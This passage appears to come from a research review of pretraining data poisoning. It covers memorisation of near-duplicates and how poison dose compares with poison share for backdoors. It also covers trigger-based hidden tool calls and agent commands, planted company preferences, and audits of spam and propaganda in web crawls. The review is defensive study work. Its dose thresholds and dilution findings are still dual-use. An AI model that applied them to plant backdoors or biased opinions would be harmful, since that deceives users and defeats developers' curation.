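The result is an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen planted string as more familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unplanted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the test ranks every planted string above every unplanted one.

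| What the model saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Original plus nine versions with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Original plus nine versions with 8 tokens changed | 0.84 |
| Original plus nine versions with 16 tokens changed | 0.78 |
| Original plus nine versions with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| A single copy | 0.59 |

Adding nine altered versions produced a gain over the single copy. With 4 tokens changed, the gain was about 90% of that from adding nine exact copies (0.28 out of 0.31). With 32 tokens changed, it was about 29%.

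Those percentages are rough because AUC flattens as it approaches 1, so the last few copies add less to it than the first few.

### How much of a copy a variant is worth

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), the later version of the work, deals with this problem by converting AUC into an equivalent number of exact copies. The researchers trained a separate model for each number of exact copies from one to ten, then looked up which number gave the same AUC as a set of altered versions. In one run, the original plus nine versions with 10 tokens changed gave the same AUC as 6.36 exact copies. Subtracting the original leaves 5.36 copies for the nine altered versions, or about 0.60 each. The average over five runs was 0.65.

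The following values are for GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Version of a 100-token string | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 1 token replaced | 0.90 |
| 5 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 20 tokens replaced | 0.45 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

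The paper's headline figure, that a near-duplicate counts for as much as 0.8 of an exact copy, therefore applies to light edits of about one token in 20, not to near-duplicates in general. Three other models of 1 to 3 billion parameters gave similar results, with values of at least 0.60 for 10 replaced tokens and 0.13 for 50. Near-duplicates from a real dataset also fitted the pattern. Those within 10 edits of the original counted for 0.71 of an exact copy, and those 41 to 50 edits away counted for 0.32.

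Paraphrases were worth less than copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, even though the random replacements garbled the text. Those copies were worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. Paraphrases that happened to share more wording with the original were worth more. Shilov and colleagues conclude that these models memorise mostly by wording, with meaning playing a limited part.

Leftover variants are therefore a good candidate for explaining the C4 result. The researchers took 100 strings that each still had about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset that had already been through near-duplicate removal. By searching 5% of the dataset and scaling up, they estimated that each string also had about 4,000 other versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some came from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow one template with the names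 changed.

They then estimated what would remain if a developer also removed repeated strings of 50 tokens. On average, about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each string would stay. Each version at that distance counts as more than 0.3 of an exact copy, so together they could equal at least 750 exact copies. The calculation extrapolates from values measured with ten versions to thousands, and it combines figures from two different datasets, SlimPajama and C4. But it shows how a string could still have the effect of a heavily repeated one after its identical copies were removed.

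For the grinder firm, the result depends on why its pages survived. If 1,000 of them are paraphrases of one pitch, they amount to 130 to 340 exact copies, provided the values still hold at that number. But in the earlier example of pages that share a fixed passage, about 570 of 1,000 survived FineWeb's method. Each would carry an exact copy of the passage, so document-level removal would have cut the number of repeats by less than half.

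The experiments are an imperfect guide to pretraining. The researchers added the strings to models that other developers had already trained, and the books came to fewer than 9 million tokens, so the strings were far more concentrated than a poisoner's text would be. It is reassuring that the values held steady across different learning rates and levels of memorisation.

AUC is also very sensitive, and can be high even if the model never repeats the strings to a user. With ten exact copies, it reached 0.96 for GPT-Neo, but the model completed only 4 of 100 strings exactly when the researchers prompted it with the first half of each.

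### Same meaning, larger models

The low value of paraphrases may not hold for larger models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked at gradients instead of memorised strings. A document's gradient is the list of small parameter changes that would make the model predict that document better. If two documents have closely aligned gradients, training on either changes the model in much the same way.

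They took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered copies of each by translating it into Chinese, French and German, deleting 5% of its words, swapping some of its characters, or capitalising every other letter. For each model, they then measured how well the gradient of an altered page aligned with that of the original, and compared this with the alignment between the gradients of two unrelated English pages.

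In weaker models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language or capitalization, and some altered pages were no closer to their originals than unrelated pages were to each other. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer. The same change appeared during training, and larger models reached a given level of alignment in fewer steps.

Kazdan and colleagues turn this into a formula for effective sample size:

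n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(s) × (n − 1) / K_eff)

- n is the number of documents the model trains on.
- n_eff is the number of unrelated documents that would give the same amount of independent training signal.
- K_eff is the effective number of different meanings in the data. Two documents drawn at random have the same meaning with probability 1/K_eff.
- ρ(s) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation between documents' gradients comes from their meaning, as opposed to their wording.
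- s is the model's scale, which covers its size, computing power and training time. (It has nothing to do with the similarity s used for MinHash.)

Suppose a model trains on a million documents with 100,000 different meanings. If ρ is 0.1, the documents are equivalent to about 500,000 unrelated ones. If a more capable model has a ρ of 0.5, the same documents are equivalent to only about 167,000 unrelated ones. Adding more documents cannot raise n_eff above K_eff/ρ unless they have new meanings.

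The formula describes a loss of variety, which is bad for the developer but does not necessarily weaken the repeated message. If 1,000 paraphrased grinder pages have aligned gradients, the model learns little new after the first few, but their updates push its parameters in the same direction and add up. Paraphrased promotion may therefore act more like plain repetition in larger models. This is an inference from the gradient results, and Kazdan and colleagues did not test it.

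A translation preserves everything in the original, while two adverts written separately may share one claim and differ in all the details, so their gradients could be much less aligned. The study's training runs used exact repeats as a stand-in for repeats of meaning, because models large enough to recognise repeated meaning were too expensive to train. The largest model trained had 344 million parameters. The formula is consistent with the idea that meaning matters more at scale, but those runs don't test that part of it.

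The two lines of work conflict less than they appear to. Shilov and colleagues measured memory for exact strings in models of at most 2.7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning. Their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, gave edited copies slightly more weight than the larger ones did, which could mean that small models depend more on wording. But the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters differed little, so the data only weakly support a trend. Repeating the paraphrase test on a much larger model would be more informative than further theory.

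Kazdan and colleagues also found that pages with similar meanings become more common as datasets grow. They converted about 190 million pages into embeddings and measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Above roughly 10 million pages, neighbours got closer much faster than expected from the smaller samples. In a dataset written entirely by language models, this began at about a tenth of that size. If such repetition harms large models, developers will have a stronger reason to compare documents by meaning.

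### What exact repeats cost the developer

Developers remove duplicates to improve the model. Lee and colleagues found that removal made datasets up to 19% smaller, and that models trained on the smaller datasets predicted text equally well and sometimes better. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much leaving exact repeats in harms the model.

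The experiments used models of 34 to 344 million parameters, trained on data in which 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. That share stayed fixed, and only the pool's size and number of repeats varied, from a large pool repeated a few times to a tiny pool repeated thousands of times. The damage was expressed as the computing power a model trained without repeats would have needed to predict new text equally well.

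The damage was greatest in the middle of the range of repeat counts. With repeats making up a tenth of its training data, the largest model did worst at somewhere between 100 and 155 repeats, where it only matched a repeat-free model trained with 67% of the compute. The smallest model did worst at about 1,400 repeats, where it lost the equivalent of 19% of its compute.

Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity fits the repeated text at the expense of learning patterns that apply more widely. A simple linear regression with duplicated data showed the same kind of peak, so the effect may not be limited to language models.

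The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, because the researchers used a curve fitted to six training runs to convert an increase in prediction error of only 1% to 4% into computing power. The most harmful number of repeats also fell as models grew, almost in inverse proportion to their size. If that trend continued, the number would be about 8 for a model with 7 billion parameters, but that is 20 times larger than any model they trained.

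Not all repetition is harmful. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a whole dataset up to about four times did almost no harm. A developer can remove accidental copies and then deliberately repeat chosen pages without contradiction, as the Olmo 3 and K2-V2 recipes do.

The incentive gives only partial protection against the grinder firm. Its 600 documents in the first example are far too few to affect a model's general performance. A developer who tunes duplicate removal to save computing power will target duplicates that make up a sizeable share of the data, and will remove the firm's pages only if the same settings happen to cover them.

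### Memorising a string and adopting an opinion

Lee and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues counted word-for-word copying, Shilov and colleagues measured how familiar a string looked to the model, and the other experiments measured gradients and prediction error. None of these studies tested which product a model would recommend. The strings planted in the Mosaic Memory work were synthetic text that contained no particular claim for a model to learn.

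The difference matters because a small edit can reverse a claim. Suppose a reviewer copies the paragraph containing the firm's sentence "this grinder does not overheat" but deletes the word "not". The reviewer's version would help a model memorise the paragraph with most of the effect of an exact copy, even though it contradicts the firm's claim about the grinder.

Paraphrases may be more useful to the firm than the Mosaic Memory values suggest. They do little to make a model memorise a particular string, but the firm doesn't need the model to repeat its exact words. Allen-Zhu and Li describe models that memorised biographies with fixed wording but could hardly use them. If promotional claims behave the same way, 1,000 differently worded pages could change a model's answers more than 1,000 identical ones, although the Mosaic Memory values would rank the identical pages higher.

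Removing duplicates can change the meaning of the remaining text. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions are often repeated across documents, so deleting repeated strings might remove the attribution and keep the content. The same could happen to a standard notice that a company paid for an article, if the notice is long enough to count as a repeated string. The model would then learn from the paid praise without the notice that a human reader would have seen.

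Both Mosaic Memory papers mention that someone might use altered copies to plant misinformation, but neither tests this. A test would have to compare the model's answers before and after training on the altered copies, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* did for product preferences.

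## Training experiments on the amount of poison

Poisoned pages that survive curation may not affect the model. Training experiments can show whether their effect depends on their number or on their share of the training data. Diluting them with ordinary text protects the model only if their share matters. If their number matters instead, curation has to remove the poisoned pages.

If a model trains on T tokens and a fraction ε of them is poison, it trains on n = εT poison tokens. In runs of equal length, n and ε always rise together, so only experiments that vary T can show which one matters. Such experiments suggest that n matters for backdoors. Much more limited evidence suggests the same for preferences between products, while damage to a model's general quality seems to depend on ε.

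### Early runs of equal length

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens. For each of four attacks, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. Because these amounts were the same for every model size, the results are consistent with measuring the dose as either a share or a number of tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.

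Three of the four attacks survived. Two of them used a trigger, which still made the models produce gibberish (denial of service) or repeat private prompts. The third needed no trigger, and the models still leaned towards the planted side in comparisons of products and facts. The fourth, a trigger meant to switch off the models' refusals, did not measurably survive, although the trigger often made the output incoherent.

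The researchers tested belief manipulation only with 0.1% of the data poisoned, which probably overstates the dose each belief needed. If the poisoned text was split equally among the attack's 100 comparisons, each had about 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the data.

Denial of service was the only attack tested at lower doses. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001% (1 million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens).

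### 250 documents in runs of different lengths

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the runs ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each run's training data at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

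Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured how much this raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded output. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

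The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The share fell about 20-fold with little change in the effect. The threshold also fits the earlier experiments. At an average of 1,680 tokens per document, the attack failed with 168,000 poison tokens and worked with 420,000, which lies between the two lowest doses Zhang and colleagues tried.

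Larger models learn more from each example, which could have cancelled the effect of diluting the poison in comparisons across model sizes. Souly and colleagues allow for this possibility. Comparisons at one model size are therefore stronger evidence. At both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, models of the same size were about equally vulnerable when the amount of clean text varied by a factor of four.

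In a further experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

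For backdoors, then, there is a good case for measuring the dose by the number of poisoned documents. Applying this to current models still requires a large extrapolation, since the longest of these runs used less than a twentieth of the tokens in Olmo 3's mix. Souly and colleagues also tested the pretrained models without turning them into assistants, so their 250 documents may not be enough to affect a finished chatbot.

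### Why ordinary text does not dilute a backdoor

Only the poisoned documents contain the trigger, so only they push the model's parameters towards the planted behaviour. The total push is roughly proportional to the number of poisoned documents, εT, and adding another trillion tokens of clean text would barely change it.

When Souly and colleagues trained some poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not establish why.

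In some settings, adding clean text makes a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the name Michael, and each answer was a name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. When a user called Michael asked about other subjects, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with other users' names and modern bird names, it did so 71.9% of the time.

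The proposed explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned set, so the model links the odd behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task would lead it to link the behaviour to the name instead. Unrelated instruction data alone did not produce the effect. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. A second model reached 77.3% with 600 outdated bird names and 7.7% with 100.

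These results come from fine-tuning, and pretraining data may already contain plenty of contrast, but they make dilution look like a poor defence against triggers. In another experiment, removing the trigger from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect. The grinder firm's pages have no trigger, so they should not benefit in this way.

Unlike a backdoor, the firm's pages also compete with opposing text, so the result for 250 documents may not carry over to opinions. The amount of opposing text varies, though. A brand name invented last month is nearly as rare as a secret trigger, and the firm may have written most of the text that contains it. The answer to a question about the best coffee grinder, by contrast, draws on text about every competitor.

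### Later tests with harder behaviours

The near-constant number of poisoned documents can be higher than 250 for some attacks. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a hidden tool call, an action that an AI agent takes only when the trigger is present. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples varied from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the 90% success rate that counted as an installed backdoor. That includes runs one step below 750 with the smallest clean set, where 750 poisoned examples would have made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

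This again supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but with a higher threshold. But the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues. The clean data's role here was to keep the backdoor conditional on the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour also appeared without the trigger.

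Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used three stages of clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers ran each model on every prompt 32 times and counted the prompts that produced the command at least once.

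| Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Success after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00005% to 0.0003% | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% to 0.003% | 0% to 1.4% in four runs |
| 50,000 | 0.01% to 0.07% | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% |

The number of poisoned examples that reliably made other models produce gibberish had no effect in these runs. Either this behaviour needs more examples or post-training removes a weak backdoor, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

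The three runs in the last row all used 50,000 documents, and the one with the middle share had the highest success rate, so neither count nor share explains the differences between them. Each result comes from a single random seed, and success rates can vary a lot between seeds. In one configuration with a 0.1% share, three seeds gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0%.

The content of the documents also mattered. At a 0.1% share, two ways of writing the poison for the same trigger gave average success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% in the largest model. A count of poisoned documents is therefore meaningful only for a given behaviour and kind of document.

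### Preferences between companies

Graf and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to the grinder firm. They trained models to favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens of ordinary web text per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

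In the test, the researchers compared the probability of each favourable answer with the probability of the same answer when the company names were swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%, and the unpoisoned base models scored between 52% and 55%. The next table gives the increase in score over an unpoisoned model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs. "Tuned" means after instruction tuning, which here was supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations.

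| Model | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The share of poison does not determine the effect on its own. In the 0.001% column, the shift nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, although the 0.1% column for base models is roughly flat. Larger models also trained on more text, so the same share amounted to more poison.

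The pattern is clearer when the results are regrouped by the number of poison tokens. This regrouping is calculated from the published figures and is not Graf and colleagues' own analysis. The calculation uses 40 training tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model trained on 2.6 billion tokens, and a poison share of 0.01% gave it 260,000 poison tokens.

| Poison tokens | Runs | Shift in base models | Shift after instruction tuning |
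|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 to 104,000 | 3 | 3.0 to 6.5 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| 260,000 to 600,000 | 4 | 9.5 to 16.0 | 1.5 to 5.5 |
| 1.0 to 2.8 million | 3 | 15.1 to 18.6 | 2.7 to 7.4 |
| 5.2 to 52 million | 5 | 18.7 to 20.7 | 0.9 to 5.6 |

In the base models, the shift rises with the count and levels off near 20 points. Four pairs of runs had nearly equal counts but shares that differed by a factor of ten.

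| Run with the higher share | Poison tokens | Base shift | Run with a tenth of that share | Poison tokens | Base shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M at 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 709M at 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 150M at 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65M at 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 709M at 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 150M at 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

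Ten times as much ordinary text per unit of poison made little difference in three of the four pairs. It may have mattered in the second pair, where the higher share of poison produced a clearly larger shift. Dilution by unrelated text therefore looks like weak protection for opinions too, at least before instruction tuning.

### Limits of the regrouping

The experiment can't separate the effect of the count from that of model size, because every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter. A rule based on the count therefore fits exactly as well as one based on share multiplied by model size. The second rule is plausible because Hu and colleagues found that model size can matter even when count and share are both constant. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens with a 0.1% share of poison, and for one trigger the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in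 the largest.

An experiment that trained models of one size on the same poison and different amounts of ordinary text would settle this. Souly and colleagues ran such an experiment for backdoors. Under either rule, though, the falling share of poison is unlikely to give much protection to a developer who enlarges the model and its training data together.

The poison for each pair consisted of only 40 distinct examples, so larger doses repeated the same text more often. The examples were a few dozen words long. If each was about 50 tokens, the smallest dose repeated each example about 13 times and the largest about 26,000 times. The plateau near 20 points may just mean that the models had nothing left to learn from those 40 examples, and more varied text might raise it. The test left room for a larger effect, because a model that always favoured the planted company would have scored 100%,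 and the highest score was 73.9%.

The researchers wrote the test questions and training examples in the same style, and the answers were direct statements that one company was better. A model could score well by learning a sentence pattern with two names in fixed places, so a high score doesn't show whether it would recommend a Citroen to someone who asked for advice on buying a small car.

Most importantly, the training data probably contained little text that contradicted the poison. The web has plenty of text about Boeing and Airbus, but few sentences that say which company makes better cargo planes. If the planted answers already dominated text on those exact questions at the lowest dose, higher doses changed little except the number of planted answers. In that case, the results show that unrelated text does not dilute an opinion, but they provide little evidence about opposing text,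 because Graf and colleagues did not vary its amount.

*Layer of Truth* gives some idea of how text that contradicts the poison can weaken its effect, because its training data consisted entirely of true and false statements about 52 facts. When all the statements were false, the models' preferences began to shift visibly after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. When half were false, the models had seen about six times that much false text by the end, yet they gave the false answer no more than a third of the time, probably because of the true statements. The comparison is rough because the shift at 1,000 steps had only begun and the models already knew the facts.

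### What instruction tuning left

Instruction tuning removed most of the preference, and the count no longer predicted how much remained. In the first matched pair, the shift fell from 9.5 to 5.5 points in the 65-million-parameter model and from 11.1 to 1.5 in the 709-million-parameter model. The run with the most poison, 52 million tokens, ended with a shift of 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the run with the least, 26,000 tokens.

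Model size mattered more. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, the same training would leave very little of the shift in a model as large as current ones.

Graf and colleagues also tested poison without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which is closer to an ordinary web page. At a 0.1% share, it shifted the base models by 17 to 20 points, about as much as the labelled version. After tuning, the shift was 9.0 points in the smallest model, 0.1 in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest. This is probably the experiment's most discouraging result for the grinder firm.

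Zhang and colleagues' results are less reassuring for developers. The preferences they planted survived both fine-tuning and preference optimisation in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They planted 100 comparisons at once, wrote the poison in five chat formats and used different post-training data, and any of these differences could explain why the preferences survived better. So it would be premature to rely on post-training to defend against biased pages.

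The firm's effective dose of 300,000 tokens in the first example is close to the dose in the first matched pair, which suggests a shift of about 10 points before instruction tuning and between 1.5 and 5.5 points after it. In a mix the size of Olmo 3's, however, the firm's share would be about 200 times lower than the lowest share tested. The estimate holds only if the token count still predicts the effect at such a low share.

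### Damage that follows the share

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their poison was much like that of the backdoor studies: a trigger followed by gibberish or by French text. But they used larger shares and did not measure whether the trigger worked. They compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned model trained in the same way, and found that the relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

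Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and ε is the poison's share. The fitted values changed with model size and during training, so there is no single exponent to apply to other models.

A simplified version of the theory shows why the share matters here. Suppose that one parameter affects the prediction of all text, and let d be its distance from the best value for clean text. Poison pushes it away with a strength of εg, where g is the push from a unit share of poison. Clean text pulls it back with a strength of about hd, where h measures how quickly errors grow with distance. The two balance when

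d ≈ εg / h

The result depends only on the share, not on the length of training. Near the best value, the error on clean text grows with the square of the distance d from that value, so the damage is about hd²/2, which is proportional to ε². A smooth theory of this kind therefore predicts a = 2.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare features of the data, which a model learns slowly and a little poison can distort a lot. They solved a simpler statistical model exactly and found that the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each feature. In one case it is 0.5 when clean data is scarce and 1 when it is ample. A single poisoned example can determine what the model learns about a feature if there are few clean examples to outweigh it. It is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in language models.

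Backdoors and general damage can therefore scale differently even when the poisoned documents are similar. Almost no clean text counteracts a backdoor, so its effect grows with the number of poisoned documents, whereas all clean text counteracts general damage, which therefore depends on the poison's share of the training data. The effect of poison on a disputed opinion should fall in between, because only text on the same subject counteracts it. With n tokens of poison and m tokens of opposing text, the relevant quantity would be n / (n + m), the poison's share of the text on either side of the dispute. The preference experiments are consistent with this if m was close to zero, but no experiment has varied n, m and the amount of unrelated text separately.

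### A filter that removes 90% of the poison

Suppose first that a filter removes 90% of the poison and leaves all other text alone. Count and share both fall to a tenth, but the benefit depends on the outcome:

- **Backdoor:** If the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, an attacker with 1,000 documents is left with 100 and fails. One with 5,000 is left with 500 and succeeds as before. Stopping the second attacker would mean removing about 98%.
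- **Preference with little opposition:** The results of Graf and colleagues for different doses give the answer directly. In the 709-million-parameter base model, cutting the share from 0.01% to 0.001% lowered the shift from 17.6 to 11.1 points. In the largest model, cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% lowered the shift only from 19.0 to 18.7, because both doses were on the plateau.
- **Disputed fact:** If false statements outnumber true ones by nine to one, removing 90% of them leaves nearly equal numbers. By the rates in *Layer of Truth*, false answers would fall from more than 55% to about 30%.
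- **General quality:** The damage falls to 10^−a of its earlier level. That is 32% if a is 0.5, 10% if a is 1, and 1% if a is 2.

Real filters also remove ordinary text. Suppose a filter removes 90% of all text, including 90% of the poison, and the developer trains once on the rest. The number of poisoned documents falls to a tenth, but their share of the training data stays the same. An attacker who planted 1,000 backdoor documents has about 100 left and fails. Under the power law, the damage to general quality does not change. The model's answer on a disputed fact should not change much either, because the filter removed text from both sides equally.

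But developers usually decide in advance how many tokens to train on. To reach the original length, they would have to repeat the filtered text ten times or filter a crawl ten times as large. With repetition, the model sees the 100 remaining backdoor documents 1,000 times in total. With a larger crawl, it sees up to 1,000 different ones, if the attacker's pages are equally common there. The filter has then reduced neither the count nor the share, although it removed 90% of the poison. (Souly and colleagues did not test whether ten readings of one document are worth as much as ten documents.)

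In a run of fixed length, the filter therefore multiplies the number of poison tokens, as well as their share, by about the enrichment ratio E. DCLM's classifier had a ratio of 3.8 for Poison Fountain's text, so the model would train on nearly four times as much of that poison as it would without the filter.

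## Audits of real crawls and released datasets

Researchers chose the dose in the training experiments, but the amount of poisoned text in real corpora is harder to measure because nobody labels it. Auditors have found a lot of spam, tens of thousands of propaganda pages in Common Crawl, and one page from a crawler trap in FineWeb. They have also found that a large Meta model memorised some state media and paid press releases. None of these audits shows that text planted for pretraining changed a model's answers.

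### Advertising in C4

Lee and colleagues ran an early audit as part of their 2021 work on deduplication. They classed 3.04% of C4's documents as near-duplicates, even though the dataset's developers had already removed repeated passages. Most clusters of near-duplicates contained only two documents, but 280 had more than 5,000 each, and the largest had 250,933.

On some sites in C4, every page was a near-duplicate. The largest of these sites had 4,883 pages, close to the size of the grinder firm's campaign. Such sites tended to sell many similar products and describe them all with one template. A 61-word passage about wedding design ideas appeared word for word 61,036 times.

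Lee and colleagues also read passages that their model had memorised and found that most tended to come from advertisements. One passage, which occurs 5,497 times in C4, gives a phone number for readers to call to arrange a meeting about their project. The model generated this passage, including the phone number, without a prompt. The advertisers presumably wrote for customers and search engines, since few people in 2019 were writing for language models.

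This mostly no longer happens. A pipeline like FineWeb's would probably cut the 4,883 pages to a handful per snapshot. The remark about advertisements is an impression based on examples, not a count. Still, this case shows that commercial text could get from the open web into a model's output without anyone planning it.

### Newer audits of spam and machine-written pages

Nobody seems to have repeated this audit for promotional pages in FineWeb or DCLM, although Zyphra found a huge cluster of apparent advertisements in DCLM. In the closest substitute, *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties, including how far commercial interests bias the text. They labelled 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, an English dataset that NVIDIA built from Common Crawl. Even the "high" tier contained pages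 with heavy commercial bias or pure marketing.

At least some marketing passes a modern quality classifier. Idahl and colleagues also compared six languages in FineWeb2, and commercial bias was among the properties that varied most, even though every language had gone through the same pipeline. The survival rate of English advertising may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in German or Finnish. The labels are approximate, because the researchers checked them against another language model's output rather than human judgements.

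Spam in smaller languages can be cruder. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an audit of Slovak FineWeb2 in which an AI agent found several groups of adult spam documents.

In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a tokenizer on a small sample of each corpus. The tokenizer merged frequent character sequences into single tokens. A fine-tuned language model, given web search results as evidence, then sorted the tokens into ordinary content and five kinds of "pollution".

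| Chinese text | Polluted share of tokens | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 2024 | 34.83% | Adult content |
| Common Crawl, 2026 | 79.52% | Adult content |
| OSCAR | 83.38% | Adult content |
| mC4 | 25.41% | Gambling |
| CulturaX | 3.36% | Gambling |
| WuDao | 0.50% | Odd or incomplete phrases |

The researchers calculated these shares over tokens with at least three Chinese characters, not over pages. Most ordinary Chinese words are shorter than that, while spam repeats long fixed phrases, so the method probably overstates how polluted the web is. The comparison between corpora is more informative. CulturaX's developers merged and cleaned text from mC4 and OSCAR, and its polluted share is far below that of either source. That implies an enrichment ratio of about 0.1 or less, so curation can work well against crude spam. The comparison provides little evidence about how well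 curation removes pages as fluent as the grinder firm's.

Fluent pages are now easy to produce. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the known errors of AI detectors. It estimates that 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing in August 2026, up from close to zero before 2022. The share was highest, at 27.5%, on the least-linked sites, which belong mainly to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. On the most-linked sites it was 11.6%.

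The 24% includes harmless machine-written text, such as a dog-walking service's home page that a chatbot tidied up. Visokay and colleagues also measured the crawl before any curation, so the share in a finished dataset could be higher or lower. Still, a firm that once needed a template to produce 5,000 pages can now have a language model write each one separately, which makes near-duplicate removal less effective against them.

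### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Auditors can look for poison more directly if they already know who publishes it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of items, partly with AI tools. Many researchers suspect that its intended audience is language models, since that would explain the volume. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched for the network's pages and reported the results in *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026).

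The researchers started from a public dashboard that tracks the network's output and the list of pages that the English-language site provides for crawlers. They then searched Common Crawl's index for the same site. The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, although the site was growing much faster than the archived part.

Each Common Crawl release has about 2 billion pages, so even if one release contained all 40,000 Pravda articles, they would make up one page in 50,000. Olmo 3 kept about one in 80 of its original web documents, and at that rate about 500 of the articles would reach training. This estimate is rough because Pravda pages may pass filters more or less often than average. The 500 would cover many different stories, so the dose for any one claim would be much smaller.

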